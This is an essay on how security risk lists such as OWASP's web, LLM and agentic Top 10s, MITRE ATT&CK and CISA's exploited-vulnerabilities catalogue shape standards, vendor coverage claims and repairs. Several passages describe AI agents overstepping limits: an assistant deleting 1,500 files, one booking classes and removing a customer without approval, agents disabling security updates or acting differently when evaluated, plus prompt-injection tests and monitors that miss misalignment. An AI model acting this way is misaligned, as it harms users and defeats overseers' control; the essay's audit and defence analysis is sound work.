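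The groups behind the effort had not yet agreed on the wording, and an official at the US Department of Homeland Security said its use would be voluntary. Gary McGraw of the security company Cigital predicted that it would lead to "zero lawsuits" and more expensive software. But Chris Wysopal of Veracode, a software testing company, said large buyers in finance and government were already putting security terms in their contracts.

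The plan did not lead to a general mandate, but some of the language spread. A 2013 purchasing guideline from the Malaysian government, *Garis Panduan Perolehan Teknologi Maklumat & Komunikasi (ICT) Kerajaan*, contains nearly the same clause about the "SANS 25". Law Insider's *Application Programming and Development Standards Sample Clauses* includes a state contract that requires contractors to base all applications on guidelines "such as" the OWASP Top 10 and the CWE/SANS Top 25. It is unclear whether New York ever applied its clause to all its software contracts. In a mailing-list message, *Re*, Wall (2011) quotes James Manico as saying that the state had for years used OWASP's contract material, which is a different text from the Top 25 clause.

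### Who cites the agentic list

OWASP released the agentic list on 10 December 2025. In slides from January 2026, Sotiropoulos listed plans to map it to several standards. He also described an "Adoption Challenge" that would offer organisations support, recognition and certification for implementing the list. Certification seems inconsistent with OWASP's warnings about the web list, though he didn't explain in the slides what a certificate would confirm.

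Several standards and guides have since cited the list or mapped their contents to it, but none of those described below requires a company to address its ten entries.

The most developed link is with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines audits with insurance. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published in May, maps the standard's requirements to the entries on the agentic list and vice versa. It also identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or stronger requirements, including agent identity, containment of running agents and checks on suppliers' components. A company could therefore hold an AIUC-1 certificate and still have gaps in its protection against the listed risks. Containment is especially important for rogue agents because it limits what an agent can do once it starts to misbehave.

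The link to AIUC-1 may give insurers a reason to care about the list. Sotiropoulos also says that Marsh, a large insurance broker, took part in the public consultation. Neither connection makes the list a condition of insurance cover, and an insurer that wanted such a condition would need a way to check whether customers met it.

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, publishes a voluntary AI governance framework. Its reference page for the list by Sotiropoulos and colleagues links to six of the ten entries, including goal hijack, but omits tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents. The framework may cover those four risks under its own headings, but a bank that relied on this page to learn what the list contains would miss them.

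The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more loosely connected to the list. One of its experts sat on the list's review board, and NIST hosts the slides by Sotiropoulos. He plans to map the list to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but OWASP would then be citing NIST, which doesn't commit NIST to anything. The list may have a better chance of entering standards through the UK. Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's code of practice on AI security. The code has since become the basis of an international standard, and an addendum on agents was in progress in January 2026.

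The most prominent official citation so far is in guidance that the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published on 1 May 2026 (NCSC-NZ, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026). In the full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies recommend that organisations analyse threats with up-to-date taxonomies and suggest OWASP's generative AI project as one source. They name the agentic list only among the further resources at the end.

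The agencies seem to have paid more attention to OWASP's older lists. They warn that the 2025 LLM list and MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI focus on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. They don't mention there that OWASP had published a list for agents five months earlier. Their appendix on basic precautions recommends the web list for analysing threats.

The guidance is advisory and carries a disclaimer that it is general in nature. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) only "urges" organisations to review it. But some of the advice is demanding. The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the law firm's assistant as long as it had access to client files.

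The agencies also discuss failures that involve no attacker. For example, an agent meant to keep a system running might turn off security updates because they require restarts. In August 2026 the Australian agency applied this part of the guidance to a real incident, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). An AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

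Some new laws are binding but don't cover how organizations deploy agents. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the act governs products, not how an agent is deployed. If the law firm gave its assistant permission to delete everything on the shared drive, the act wouldn't cover that decision.

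### Auditing for goal hijack and rogue agents

An auditor could begin with the controls for goal hijack that Trent (2026) proposes in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. He advises companies to lock each agent's goal, keep a record of its versions and require approval for any important change. Before an agent does anything with serious consequences, another check should confirm that its plan still fits the original task. An auditor can easily verify that the approvals exist, but verifying that the plan check works is harder because a person or another model has to interpret the plan.

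The auditor could also test the assistant directly by sending it 100 emails with hidden instructions and asking for summaries. If each email had a 3% chance of causing a leak, the assistant would have only about a 5% chance of leaking nothing (0.97¹⁰⁰), so a test with no leaks would be good evidence against a rate much above 3%. But at a rate of 1%, the assistant would pass the same test 37% of the time, and an attacker who sent 300 such emails would have a 95% chance of causing at least one leak. These figures also assume that attackers' emails are no more effective than the auditor's.

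The main difference between prompt injection and SQL injection is that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. An auditor can get firmer evidence by testing a limit outside the model. For example, they can use the assistant's account to send an attachment to an unknown address and check whether the mail system holds it for approval. If it does, the same limit should apply when a hidden instruction has fooled the assistant.

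For rogue agents, the evidence depends on what made the agent misbehave. If an attacker has taken it over, ordinary security checks are useful. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that organisations keep a registry of trusted agents and deny access to any agent that isn't in it. An auditor can test this with an unregistered agent.

Misalignment involves no hostile message to imitate, so an auditor could instead give the assistant another 4,000 files to sort and an impossible deadline, and watch whether it deletes any. However, the agencies warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, so good behaviour in the test would be weak evidence of how the assistant behaves in normal use.

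The auditor would learn more by checking what the assistant can do. They could try to delete 1,500 test files through its account, confirm that the system blocks this, and restore some files from a backup. They could also compare the assistant's report of a finished job with the number of files on the drive, and check that it can't alter its own logs. The agencies recommend similar comparisons and similar protection for logs. These checks would show that the firm can limit and detect the damage, but not that the assistant has the aims the firm intended.

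The agencies also recommend detecting "goal drift" by comparing an agent's current objective with an approved one. This comparison might expose a hijacked assistant whose objective had changed to sending out merger files. It would probably miss the deletion, because the recorded objective of sorting 4,000 files by noon could have matched the approved one throughout. Even after the deletion, an auditor could correctly report that the control was in place and working.

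## How lists shape security products and claims of coverage

Buyers can ask vendors about each entry on a risk list, and vendors can organize their marketing around the same entries. A company that has to tell an auditor how it handles a listed risk will find vendors with an answer ready. In OWASP's announcement of September 2026, Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, discussed the rise of excessive agency to third place on the LLM list. "That tells enterprises where to start," he said, and he advised them to contain what a fooled agent can reach. He may be right, but Zenity sells security for agents. The same announcement presents an expanded OWASP directory of AI security products, with separate views for generative AI, agents and simulated attacks, so a buyer can go from the list to the products without leaving OWASP's website.

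When asked about a listed risk, vendors usually say their product covers it. But "covers" can mean anything from reliable prevention to a single rule that catches one version of an attack.

### Firewalls and scanners for the web list

In 2008, the payment card council advised that web application firewalls should react to the OWASP Top 10, which was easier for vendors to achieve for some entries than for others. A firewall can block an injection attack, such as a search query that contains database commands. But if a photo shop has broken access control and doesn't check who has paid for a picture, a thief's request for it looks just like a customer's, so the firewall lets it through. A vendor could still list both entries on a datasheet, even though its product was much better at stopping injection.

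Scanners are the other main product built around the web list. A scanner visits every page it can find, types trial attacks into the forms and checks the responses for signs of a flaw. Vendors often marketed scanners as "point-and-click" replacements for a human tester, according to Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*. They tested eleven scanners, eight commercial and three open-source, priced from nothing to $32,500. They built a working photo-sharing site with 16 flaws representative of those in the OWASP Top 10. Each scanner ran in three modes. In the first it got only the site's address, in the second it also got a login, and in the third a person first guided it through the vulnerable pages.

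Eight of the 16 flaws were missed by every scanner in every mode. No scanner found more than six, while a group of students with average security skills found 15. Price was a poor guide to quality, since a £125 scanner found six flaws and one that cost at least $17,550 found five. The maker of a third scanner claimed its default mode caught 95% of vulnerabilities. This scanner found one of the 16 flaws when given only the address, and four when given the most help.

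The results for SQL injection show how a truthful claim of coverage can mislead. All eleven scanners found the SQL injection flaw in the site's login form, so every vendor could have said that its scanner detected SQL injection. But none found a second SQL injection flaw, in which an attacker registers with a database command as their first name, and the command runs later when another page searches for users with similar names. To detect it, a scanner had to create an account and then visit the other page. Five scanners created accounts but still missed the flaw.

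The scanners also missed a flaw that let customers apply the same coupon repeatedly until an order cost nothing. Bau, Bursztein and colleagues studied eight leading scanners in *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing* (2010) and also found that many of them failed to detect attacks that the site stores and triggers later.

These tests are old, and Doupé and colleagues used only one site, so the results don't show how well today's scanners work. But vendors have a reason to build tools for the listed risks. OWASP relies heavily on data from such tools, so their findings help keep those risks on the web list.

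### What it takes to cover an attack technique

MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions. It doesn't rank its entries, but vendors and buyers count how many of them a product covers, much as they do with a Top 10. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) found 19 security vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising. The paper also cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to evaluate the products they had installed.

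The catalogue has three levels. A tactic is the attacker's purpose, such as stealing data. A technique is a general method of achieving it, and a procedure is exactly what one attacker did. Endpoint detection products, which watch laptops and servers for signs of an attack, work mostly at the level of procedures. Their vendors write rules that describe specific suspicious behaviour and tag each rule with one or more techniques. A technique then counts as covered if at least one rule has its tag.

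The security company Elastic has a rule that detects email traffic on port 26, an unusual channel that one family of malware uses. Elastic tags the rule "Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol", which means smuggling data out by an unexpected route. This rule alone is enough to count the technique as covered, even though it would not detect an attacker who used any other route.

Virkud and colleagues analysed the rules of three commercial products as of October 2022, when the catalogue had 191 techniques. Carbon Black covered 55% of them, Splunk 52% and Elastic 48%. Splunk and Elastic also give each rule a risk score to help analysts decide which alerts to look at first. High-risk rules alone covered only 25% of the techniques in Splunk and 26% in Elastic. The number of rules per technique varied widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while in each product roughly a tenth of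 the techniques had a single rule.

Gaps in coverage aren't necessarily a sign of negligence. All three products lacked rules for 53 of the techniques, and the researchers could explain all but two of these omissions. Some techniques happen where the products can't detect them, as when an attacker studies a company's social media accounts. Others look so much like normal activity that a rule would mostly produce false alarms. A vendor that wanted to claim 100% coverage could add such rules anyway, but its customers would probably be worse off.

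Vendors also disagree about which technique a rule detects. The researchers identified 37 threats, such as particular malware or criminal groups, that at least two of the products target by name. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique tag. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of the same Windows program. Elastic tagged its rule as a sign that an attacker was controlling the machine, while Splunk tagged its rule as a sign of data theft. Both tags were reasonable, but such differences mean that two products can report different coverage even when they detect the same events. They can also report the same coverage while detecting different attacks.

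MITRE advises against using the catalogue as a checklist. A cyber risk company told the researchers that its customers often do so anyway, and take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". But a product can cover more techniques and still detect fewer attacks. Suppose one product has rules for all of ten techniques but catches only 10% of the attacks that use each, while another has rules for only six but catches 80% of the attacks that use those. If attackers use the ten techniques equally often, the first product detects 10% of attacks and the second detects 48%.

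### The vendors that left MITRE's tests

Public testing is one way to find out what a product detects. MITRE has run such tests since 2019. It chooses a real type of attacker, tells vendors in advance, simulates the attack and publishes what each product detected. MITRE says it does not rank the vendors.

In 2023, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score in MITRE's test of security products, yet CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025). They counted steps that their products had recorded without raising an alert. In 2024, MITRE added harmless activity to make the test more realistic. Some vendors responded by setting their products to raise alerts about all kinds of noise, which would overwhelm a real security team.

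In 2025 three of the largest vendors pulled out of the MITRE evaluations. Microsoft announced its withdrawal in June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). All three said they wanted to concentrate on their products. In its statement, Palo Alto Networks also mentioned its "100% technique-level detections" in the two previous rounds. The number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

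Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking part takes a lot of staff time. He also conceded that MITRE may have made the test too hard that year, and that it had let its annual planning forum with vendors lapse. Others blamed the marketing. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, said the tests had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of security. CrowdStrike itself took part in 2025 and reported detecting 100% of the attack. These explanations are compatible, since vendors can more easily give up a test that requires a lot of engineering time once its results no longer impress anyone.

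The departures made the results less useful. In 2024, about two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack. In 2025, with the weaker participants gone, the average was close to 100%, and Techzine doubted that a good test could produce such uniform results. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek offered several explanations for a vendor's claim of 100%, including selective reporting and settings that nobody would use in practice. Still, Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* defends independent testing because buyers can't easily see inside a security product. MITRE planned to revive the forum for 2026, but customers of the three absent companies had no 2025 MITRE results to check the vendors' claims against.

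### Ten out of ten on the agentic list

Three months after leaving MITRE's test, and within a day or so of the agentic list's release, Palo Alto Networks claimed "mitigation coverage across all 10" risks in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025). The company described protections for four entries and briefly mentioned a fifth, goal hijack. It did not name the other five, which include cascading failures and rogue agents. Given the timing, it had presumably matched existing features to OWASP's new headings.

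Palo Alto Networks' later *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* explains the risk in each of the ten entries, recommends protections and describes how the company's product, Prisma AIRS, helps. The table lists the most specific feature the guide describes for each entry. These are the vendor's claims, not test results.

| Entry | Most specific feature in the guide | In the December 2025 post |
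|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | Scans user input, tool traffic and retrieved documents for attempts to redirect the agent | Brief mention |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Limits each agent to the tools it has permission to use | Yes |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Tracks each agent's identity and permissions over time | Yes |
| ASI04 Supply chain | Keeps an inventory of components and scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions | Yes |
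| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Checks the agent's output before it takes effect | No |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Inspects retrieved material before it reaches the model | Yes |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Requires particular encryption protocols for messages between agents | No |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Blocks outputs that contain malicious instructions or conflict with the context | No |
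| ASI09 Exploitation of human trust | Filters instructions designed to exploit a user's trust | No |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Detects contact with attackers' servers and attempts to run malicious code | No |

Three components provide all of this coverage. One governs what each agent may do, another scans text and traffic while the agent runs, and the third tracks permissions and settings. The scanning and tracking components appear under all ten entries. That is reasonable in principle, since a single limit on permissions can reduce many risks. But the number ten comes from how OWASP divided up the subject, so covering all ten entries doesn't mean a product has ten separate defences.

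The descriptions for ASI08 and ASI10 are vaguer than most, especially about failures that involve no attacker. For cascading failures, the company recommends limiting how many actions an agent can chain together, detecting loops and stopping the agent automatically when its activity becomes unsafe. It says Prisma AIRS places "explicit limits" on plans, but doesn't say what those limits are or which component applies them. The other details are mostly about malicious instructions and unsafe output. Suppose one agent misreads an invoice as £90,000 instead of £9,000, and other agents then approve the payment, move the money and update the accounts. None of their messages would be malicious. A check for outputs that conflict with the context might catch the error if it compared the payment with the original invoice.

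For rogue agents, Palo Alto Networks recommends defining each agent's normal behaviour and cutting off any agent that appears to be acting against its company's interests. Its product's most specific feature is detecting contact with the servers that attackers use to control compromised machines. That would help if an attacker had taken over the law firm's assistant, but the assistant that deleted 1,500 files had no need to contact such a server. Palo Alto Networks also says in its guide that the product limits the privileges of a "compromised or misaligned agent", which could have protected the files if the firm had restricted deletion. It says the product monitors "agent intent" as well, but doesn't explain how.

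The description of ASI09 has a similar gap. The company advises buyers to look out for emotional pressure and made-up explanations in an agent's output, but the feature it describes filters instructions that an attacker sends in. Other entries also have gaps, such as one where the company recommends automatically revoking permissions that an agent no longer uses but doesn't describe a feature that does it. Still, its most concrete features tend to look for something hostile, such as a malicious web address or a hidden instruction. One vendor's guide can't establish that the whole market has this bias, but it shows how a vendor can claim that its product covers an entry while giving much more detail about one half of it.

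### Six out of ten, with reasons

*SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, presents a guardrail, a separate model that checks text going into or coming out of an agent. The team makes a more modest claim of coverage, having found that its own risk taxonomy covers six of the ten entries on OWASP's agentic list, eight of the ten on OWASP's 2025 LLM list, and eight of the 17 threats in OWASP's agent taxonomy.

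The gaps exist because SingGuard is designed to check one message at a time, either the user's request or the agent's response, and keeps no record of earlier messages. This makes it easy to deploy, and in its fast mode each check takes only about 50 milliseconds. But it also prevents the guardrail from detecting a failure that develops over several steps or between several agents.

Li and colleagues sort everything they leave out into three groups. The first is failures of whole systems of agents, such as cascading failures and poisoned messages between agents. The second is how a company builds and governs its systems, including isolation, audit logs and supply chain integrity. The third is weaknesses in the model itself, such as misinformation it makes up. These groups cover at least three of the four missing agentic entries: the supply chain, communication between agents, and cascading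 failures.

A guardrail may cover only part of a category it addresses. SingGuard checks for injected instructions that hijack an agent, but the team acknowledges that it can't detect a hijack that happens gradually over many messages. An attacker could first ask the law firm's assistant to list recent mergers, then to collect the files in one folder, and finally to share the folder with an outside "adviser". Each request might look ordinary by itself.

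The law firm's deletion would be even harder for SingGuard to catch. The request to sort 4,000 files by noon was harmless. A command to delete 1,500 files might look dangerous, but it would be correct if the solicitor had asked for a clean-up. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the command with the request, and SingGuard examines each separately.

The team's largest model achieved an F1 score of 91.3% on examples adapted from five public collections. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of threats that the guardrail catches. The researchers had removed examples in which the risk wasn't visible in a single request, so the score leaves out failures that the guardrail wasn't designed to catch. All their models scored at least 94% on the other two tests, but the researchers wrote those tests as well as the taxonomy and the training data, and they warn that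 this may have inflated the results.

King, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Georgia also report incomplete coverage, in their case for a test dataset. For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), they recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with planted attacks. They found that a detector generally works better if it can see the operating system's record of which files a program opened and which servers it contacted, as well as the agent's messages. Their attacks span 14 of 25 categories from the 2025 LLM list and an early version of OWASP's agent taxonomy, and they mark three of the 14 as partial matches. Going by OWASP's numbering, one of the partial matches is misaligned and deceptive behaviour, while rogue agents and cascading hallucinations are missing.

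The labels in this collection are also based on attacks. King and colleagues label a session benign if they planted no attack in it. If an agent deleted a user's files on its own initiative in one of those sessions, the session would still be labeled benign, and a detector trained on it would learn, if anything, that such deletions are normal. This labeling makes sense for a study of attacks, but a vendor that trained a product on such data would have no basis for claiming that the product detects misalignment, even if it detected attacks very well.

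These examples suggest that vendors make fewer and vaguer claims about cascading failures and rogue agents than about risks such as tool misuse, but there are too few examples to generalize to the market. A fair comparison would need several vendors to report which failures they tested under each entry, how often their product stopped those failures, and how often it interrupted legitimate work. Even marking coverage of each entry as full, partial or absent, as King and colleagues do for their categories, would improve on a claim to cover all ten.

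The Agent Control Standard, donated to OWASP in 2026, could make some claims of coverage easier to check because it deals with enforcing limits while an agent is running. WitnessAI, a new sponsor of the project, called it an important step. OWASP's announcement explains the standard's purpose but not its individual requirements. In the announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, argues that security teams should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable limits on what it can access, decide and do. Such limits would also apply to failures without an attacker, and a buyer could test one by asking an agent to exceed it.

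## What gets funded and fixed, and what is neglected

If risk lists steer security work, companies should spend more on listed risks than on comparable unlisted ones, and fix them sooner. Both predictions are hard to check because companies seldom publish their security budgets, and people usually already worry about a flaw before it gets onto a list. Executives have described in interviews how they set priorities, but repair times are better evidence because they show what companies did.

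### How executives explain their budgets

For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them heads of information security at large organisations. By far the most common answers to what drives security spending were "perceived risk reduction" and "compliance". Few executives mentioned customers' requirements, which is a little surprising because the backers of the Top 25 had high hopes for purchasing contracts.

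The answers varied more when the researchers asked how executives decide which threats to deal with first. Industry best practices and formal frameworks ranked highest, ahead of past attacks on the executive's own firm. Most of those who chose "best practices" said they relied on a simple framework such as the SANS Top 20 Critical Controls. So a short list did help them set priorities, but it was a list of safeguards rather than risks. A company can budget for a safeguard directly, whereas with a list of risks it first has to work out what would reduce each one.

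Several executives said that invoking compliance was the most reliable way to get a project funded. This suggests how an OWASP entry could affect a budget, since a security chief could ask for money to prevent injection once the payment card standard required it. But compliance didn't seem to win generous funding. Three of the four executives who said their senior managers didn't support them also said compliance was their main argument for more money. One executive who had won a much larger budget tried to mention compliance last, because too many security programmes aim for "the minimum thing I have to do to get a check mark".

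Lists may affect how companies divide a budget more than they affect its size. *A Large-Scale Firm Level Cybersecurity Posture Dataset* (2024), which draws on these interviews, concludes that frameworks can help a firm decide "which widgets to buy" but not how much to spend in total. Money wasn't the main constraint for most of the firms. Budgets had grown for 88% of the executives, and outside government, finding skilled staff to carry out the projects was harder than getting funding.

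One executive described an organisation that scored its risks with a complex framework, then often ignored the top ten and worked on the eleventh because the security team thought it mattered most. The team was considering a simpler framework that would support its view. Moore and colleagues ask whether companies use frameworks to form their beliefs about risk or to support beliefs they already hold. If many companies choose frameworks that support their existing beliefs, their spending will match their chosen list even though the list didn't influence the spending.

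The interviews make it plausible that lists affect budgets through best practice and compliance, but they are weak evidence about the size of any effect. IBM sponsored the study and found most of the participants, and the researchers describe their findings as exploratory. Executives also have an obvious reason to say that they spend money to reduce risk.

### The catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

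The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published since November 2021, allows a more direct test. It lists individual flaws in particular products, such as one version of Microsoft's email server. CISA adds a flaw if it has a standard identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers are trying to exploit it, and the owner of an affected system can do something about it. The catalogue isn't ranked, but each entry has a deadline by which federal agencies must act.

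CISA created the catalogue because companies can't fix every vulnerability. According to *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, more than 25,000 new ones came out in 2022 alone, and attackers never use most of them.

Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, compared how long organisations took to fix flaws listed in the catalog and flaws that were not, using scans of more than a million organisations by Bitsight, a security ratings company. The estimated median was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones. Some flaws were still open when the study ended, so Edwards estimated the medians using survival analysis, which accounts for unfinished cases.

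The catalogue should not get credit for the whole 447-day difference, because companies tend to fix critical flaws first. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample had a "critical" severity score, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones. If companies ignored the catalogue completely and always took 100 days to fix a critical flaw and 700 days to fix any other, listed flaws would take 340 days on average and unlisted ones 520. The catalogue would have caused none of that 180-day difference.

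Edwards also compared flaws of similar severity. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. For medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference.

The medium-severity result is the most informative, because the catalogue is meant to tell companies which flaws attackers are using, whatever their severity score. If listing alone made companies act, the effect should be clearest for medium flaws, which have little else to mark them as urgent. The sample may have included few of them, though, because it covered only about a fifth of the catalogue. For critical flaws, the remaining gap could come from the catalogue or from the attacks themselves, since a flaw that criminals are using also gets news coverage, warnings from the manufacturer and calls from worried customers. Edwards found that organisations fixed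 flaws linked to ransomware about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws, so they do respond to differences in danger among listed flaws.

### What deadlines add

Federal agencies and private companies can read the same catalogue, but the deadlines bind only the agencies. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations 34.2%. Edwards reports that agencies were 63% more likely overall to meet a deadline; the average difference was about 15 percentage points.

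The deadlines probably explain much of this difference, since both groups had the same information. But the agencies may already have been repairing flaws faster before the catalogue existed. Edwards could have tested this by comparing the two groups on unlisted flaws, which had no catalogue deadline. If agencies repaired those faster too, the deadlines would explain less of the difference. According to SecurityWeek, CISA didn't penalise agencies that missed the deadlines, so any effect the deadlines had came from the instruction itself and from having to report progress.

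Goldstein and colleagues, writing for CISA, report a similar pattern. The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% among the state and local governments and infrastructure operators that use CISA's scanning service, none of which had a binding deadline. The 31% drop might be due to the list itself, to the scanning service telling users about their own flaws, or to a general improvement in patching.

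CISA's estimate of the time saved is far smaller than Edwards's. Goldstein and colleagues found that listed flaws took nine days less to fix on average, or 36 days less on internet-facing systems. They report means, while Edwards reports medians, and they may have studied better-run organisations. Anyone who quotes a figure for how much the catalogue speeds up repairs should say which estimate it comes from.

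Kopriva (2025), in *How quickly do we patch?*, looked for changes over time in 30 months of data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. For most of the listed flaws that Shodan could detect, the number of vulnerable systems fell slowly and then levelled out. Kopriva attributed the sharp drops that did occur to companies retiring old products. For example, vulnerable Microsoft Exchange servers disappeared in large numbers soon after Microsoft ended support for the 2013 version.

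If adding a flaw to the catalogue set off a rush to repair it, some of these charts should show a sudden fall soon afterwards. Kopriva didn't report one. This is only modest evidence against a large effect, because CISA had added many of the entries before the data began, and any rush to fix those would already have been over. A better study would compare the repair rate for each new entry in the month before CISA listed it and the month after.

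The catalogue may also be becoming less effective. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, publishes a large annual study of data breaches. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in the latest study fully repaired only 26% of their listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon's researchers blamed "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them", and the typical organisation did have more listed flaws to fix than the year before. A list helps people set priorities partly by being short, and the catalogue had about 1,380 entries by July 2025.

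CISA no longer sets deadlines by listing alone. Under a directive that CISA (2026) announced in June, listing is one of four factors, along with whether the affected system is open to the public, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that agencies get three days for the most dangerous combinations and can leave low-risk flaws until a system's next major upgrade. They have until about 7 December 2026 to meet the new timelines in every case. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs doubted that anyone would make sure agencies assess these risks properly instead of treating the assessment as a formality, given the cuts to CISA's budget and staff.

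These results are a little discouraging for anyone hoping that a Top 10 will change what companies repair. CISA's catalogue is much easier to act on, because each entry names a product and comes with a remedy, usually an update. A company that reads "Injection" on the web list still has to find its own injection flaws. Vendors such as Tenable and Qualys have also built the catalogue into their products, so customers can see listed flaws without looking them up. Yet Edwards found that organisations fixed only 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline. A Top 10 probably has less effect on repairs than the catalogue does, although it could also influence training and design, which repair times don't measure.

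### Passing the Top 10

The software testing company Veracode has reported for years how many of the applications it tests pass against the web list. An application passes if the tests find none of the listed weaknesses. The table combines figures from Veracode's *2025 State of Software Security* and *2026 State of Software Security*.

| Edition of the study | Applications tested | Passed against the web list |
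|---|---|---|
| Volume 1 (2009 data) | 1,591 | 23% |
| Volume 10 (about 2020) | 85,000 | 32% |
| 2025 | 457,000 | 52% |
| 2026 | 1.6 million | 50% |

Veracode may have measured the long-term rise in the pass rate inconsistently. According to a footnote in the 2025 edition, the historical figures come only from static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. But the 52.3% pass rate corresponds exactly to the 47.7% failure rate that the same edition gives for all types of test combined. The edition's chart of static tests alone appears to show a failure rate of about 69%, which would mean a pass rate of 31%, roughly the same as in 2020. Most of the recent improvement might therefore disappear if the pass rate were measured consistently.

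Another problem is that the sample, which consists of applications submitted to Veracode, has grown nearly a thousandfold. If newer customers tend to have simpler or better-written software, the pass rate would rise without any company improving its code. OWASP has also revised the list several times, so applications in 2025 were not tested against the same list as those in 2009.

Even if the improvement is real, the list may not have caused it. Veracode gives part of the credit to regulation, including US rules that require government suppliers to attest to how they develop software. In IT Brew's *Despite a failing grade, application security is increasingly passing ‘Top 10’ tests* (2025), Wysopal also credits better tools and more attention from company leaders. On this account, the list was used to measure progress, while regulators and managers provided most of the pressure to improve.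 A different list might have worked just as well.

The 2026 results don't fit well with the idea that companies concentrate on listed risks. The share of applications with any flaw fell from 80% to 78%, while the share with a flaw from the web list rose from 48% to 50%. If developers were prioritizing the listed risks, one would expect those flaws to decline at least as fast as the rest. Both changes are small, though, and the sample more than tripled in between, so the evidence isn't strong.

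Severity labels alone don't seem to make developers fix flaws much faster. Veracode found in its 2025 report that teams took 252 days to fix half of their flaws overall, and only about a month less to fix half of their high-severity flaws than half of their less severe ones. Wysopal blames slow repairs partly on companies splitting responsibility between teams. All of those teams can learn from a list that a flaw is important and still not know which of them should fix it.

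A rising pass rate is also weak evidence about breaches. In its 2025 edition, Veracode quotes Verizon's finding that breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability rose 180% in a year. About 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest study began this way, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords as a starting point for breaches for the first time in the study's 19 years.

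Passing the test may still be useful. Many breached organisations never use Veracode, and attackers often get in through products the victim bought from someone else, such as email servers. Without the improvement, there might have been even more breaches. But an attacker needs only one way in. If a company has five applications, each with an independent 52% chance of passing, the chance that all five pass is about 4%. Even applications that pass could have weaknesses the tests can't detect.

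### McGraw's objection and the replies

In early 2009 Gary McGraw of Cigital responded to the new Top 25 with an InformIT column, *Top 11 Reasons Why Top 10 (or Top 25) Lists Don’t Work*. He divided software defects into bugs in the code and flaws in the design. A search box that runs a visitor's text as a database command has a bug, while a website that lets anyone who enters a customer's date of birth reset that customer's password has a design flaw, even if every line of code does what the programmer intended. McGraw estimated that defects split about evenly between the two, and argued that top-ten lists draw attention to bugs and away from design flaws.

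McGraw also argued that the lists help auditors more than developers. A list of common mistakes makes code easier to check, but a programmer who knows that injection is dangerous may still not know how to write a safe query. McGraw thought teaching people the right way to build something was cheaper than warning them about "an infinite set of wrong things". He accepted that lists get programmers thinking about attackers, and that almost any attention to software security was welcome.

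The history of SQL injection gives McGraw's argument some support. Sixteen years later, Wysopal told IT Brew that programmers often still don't use the quick fix, the parameterised query. He thinks the problem persists because most people work as developers for only 10 or 15 years, so there are always new ones who haven't learned about it. McGraw could take this as evidence that lists don't educate anyone, though a supporter of lists could reply that newcomers are the people who need them.

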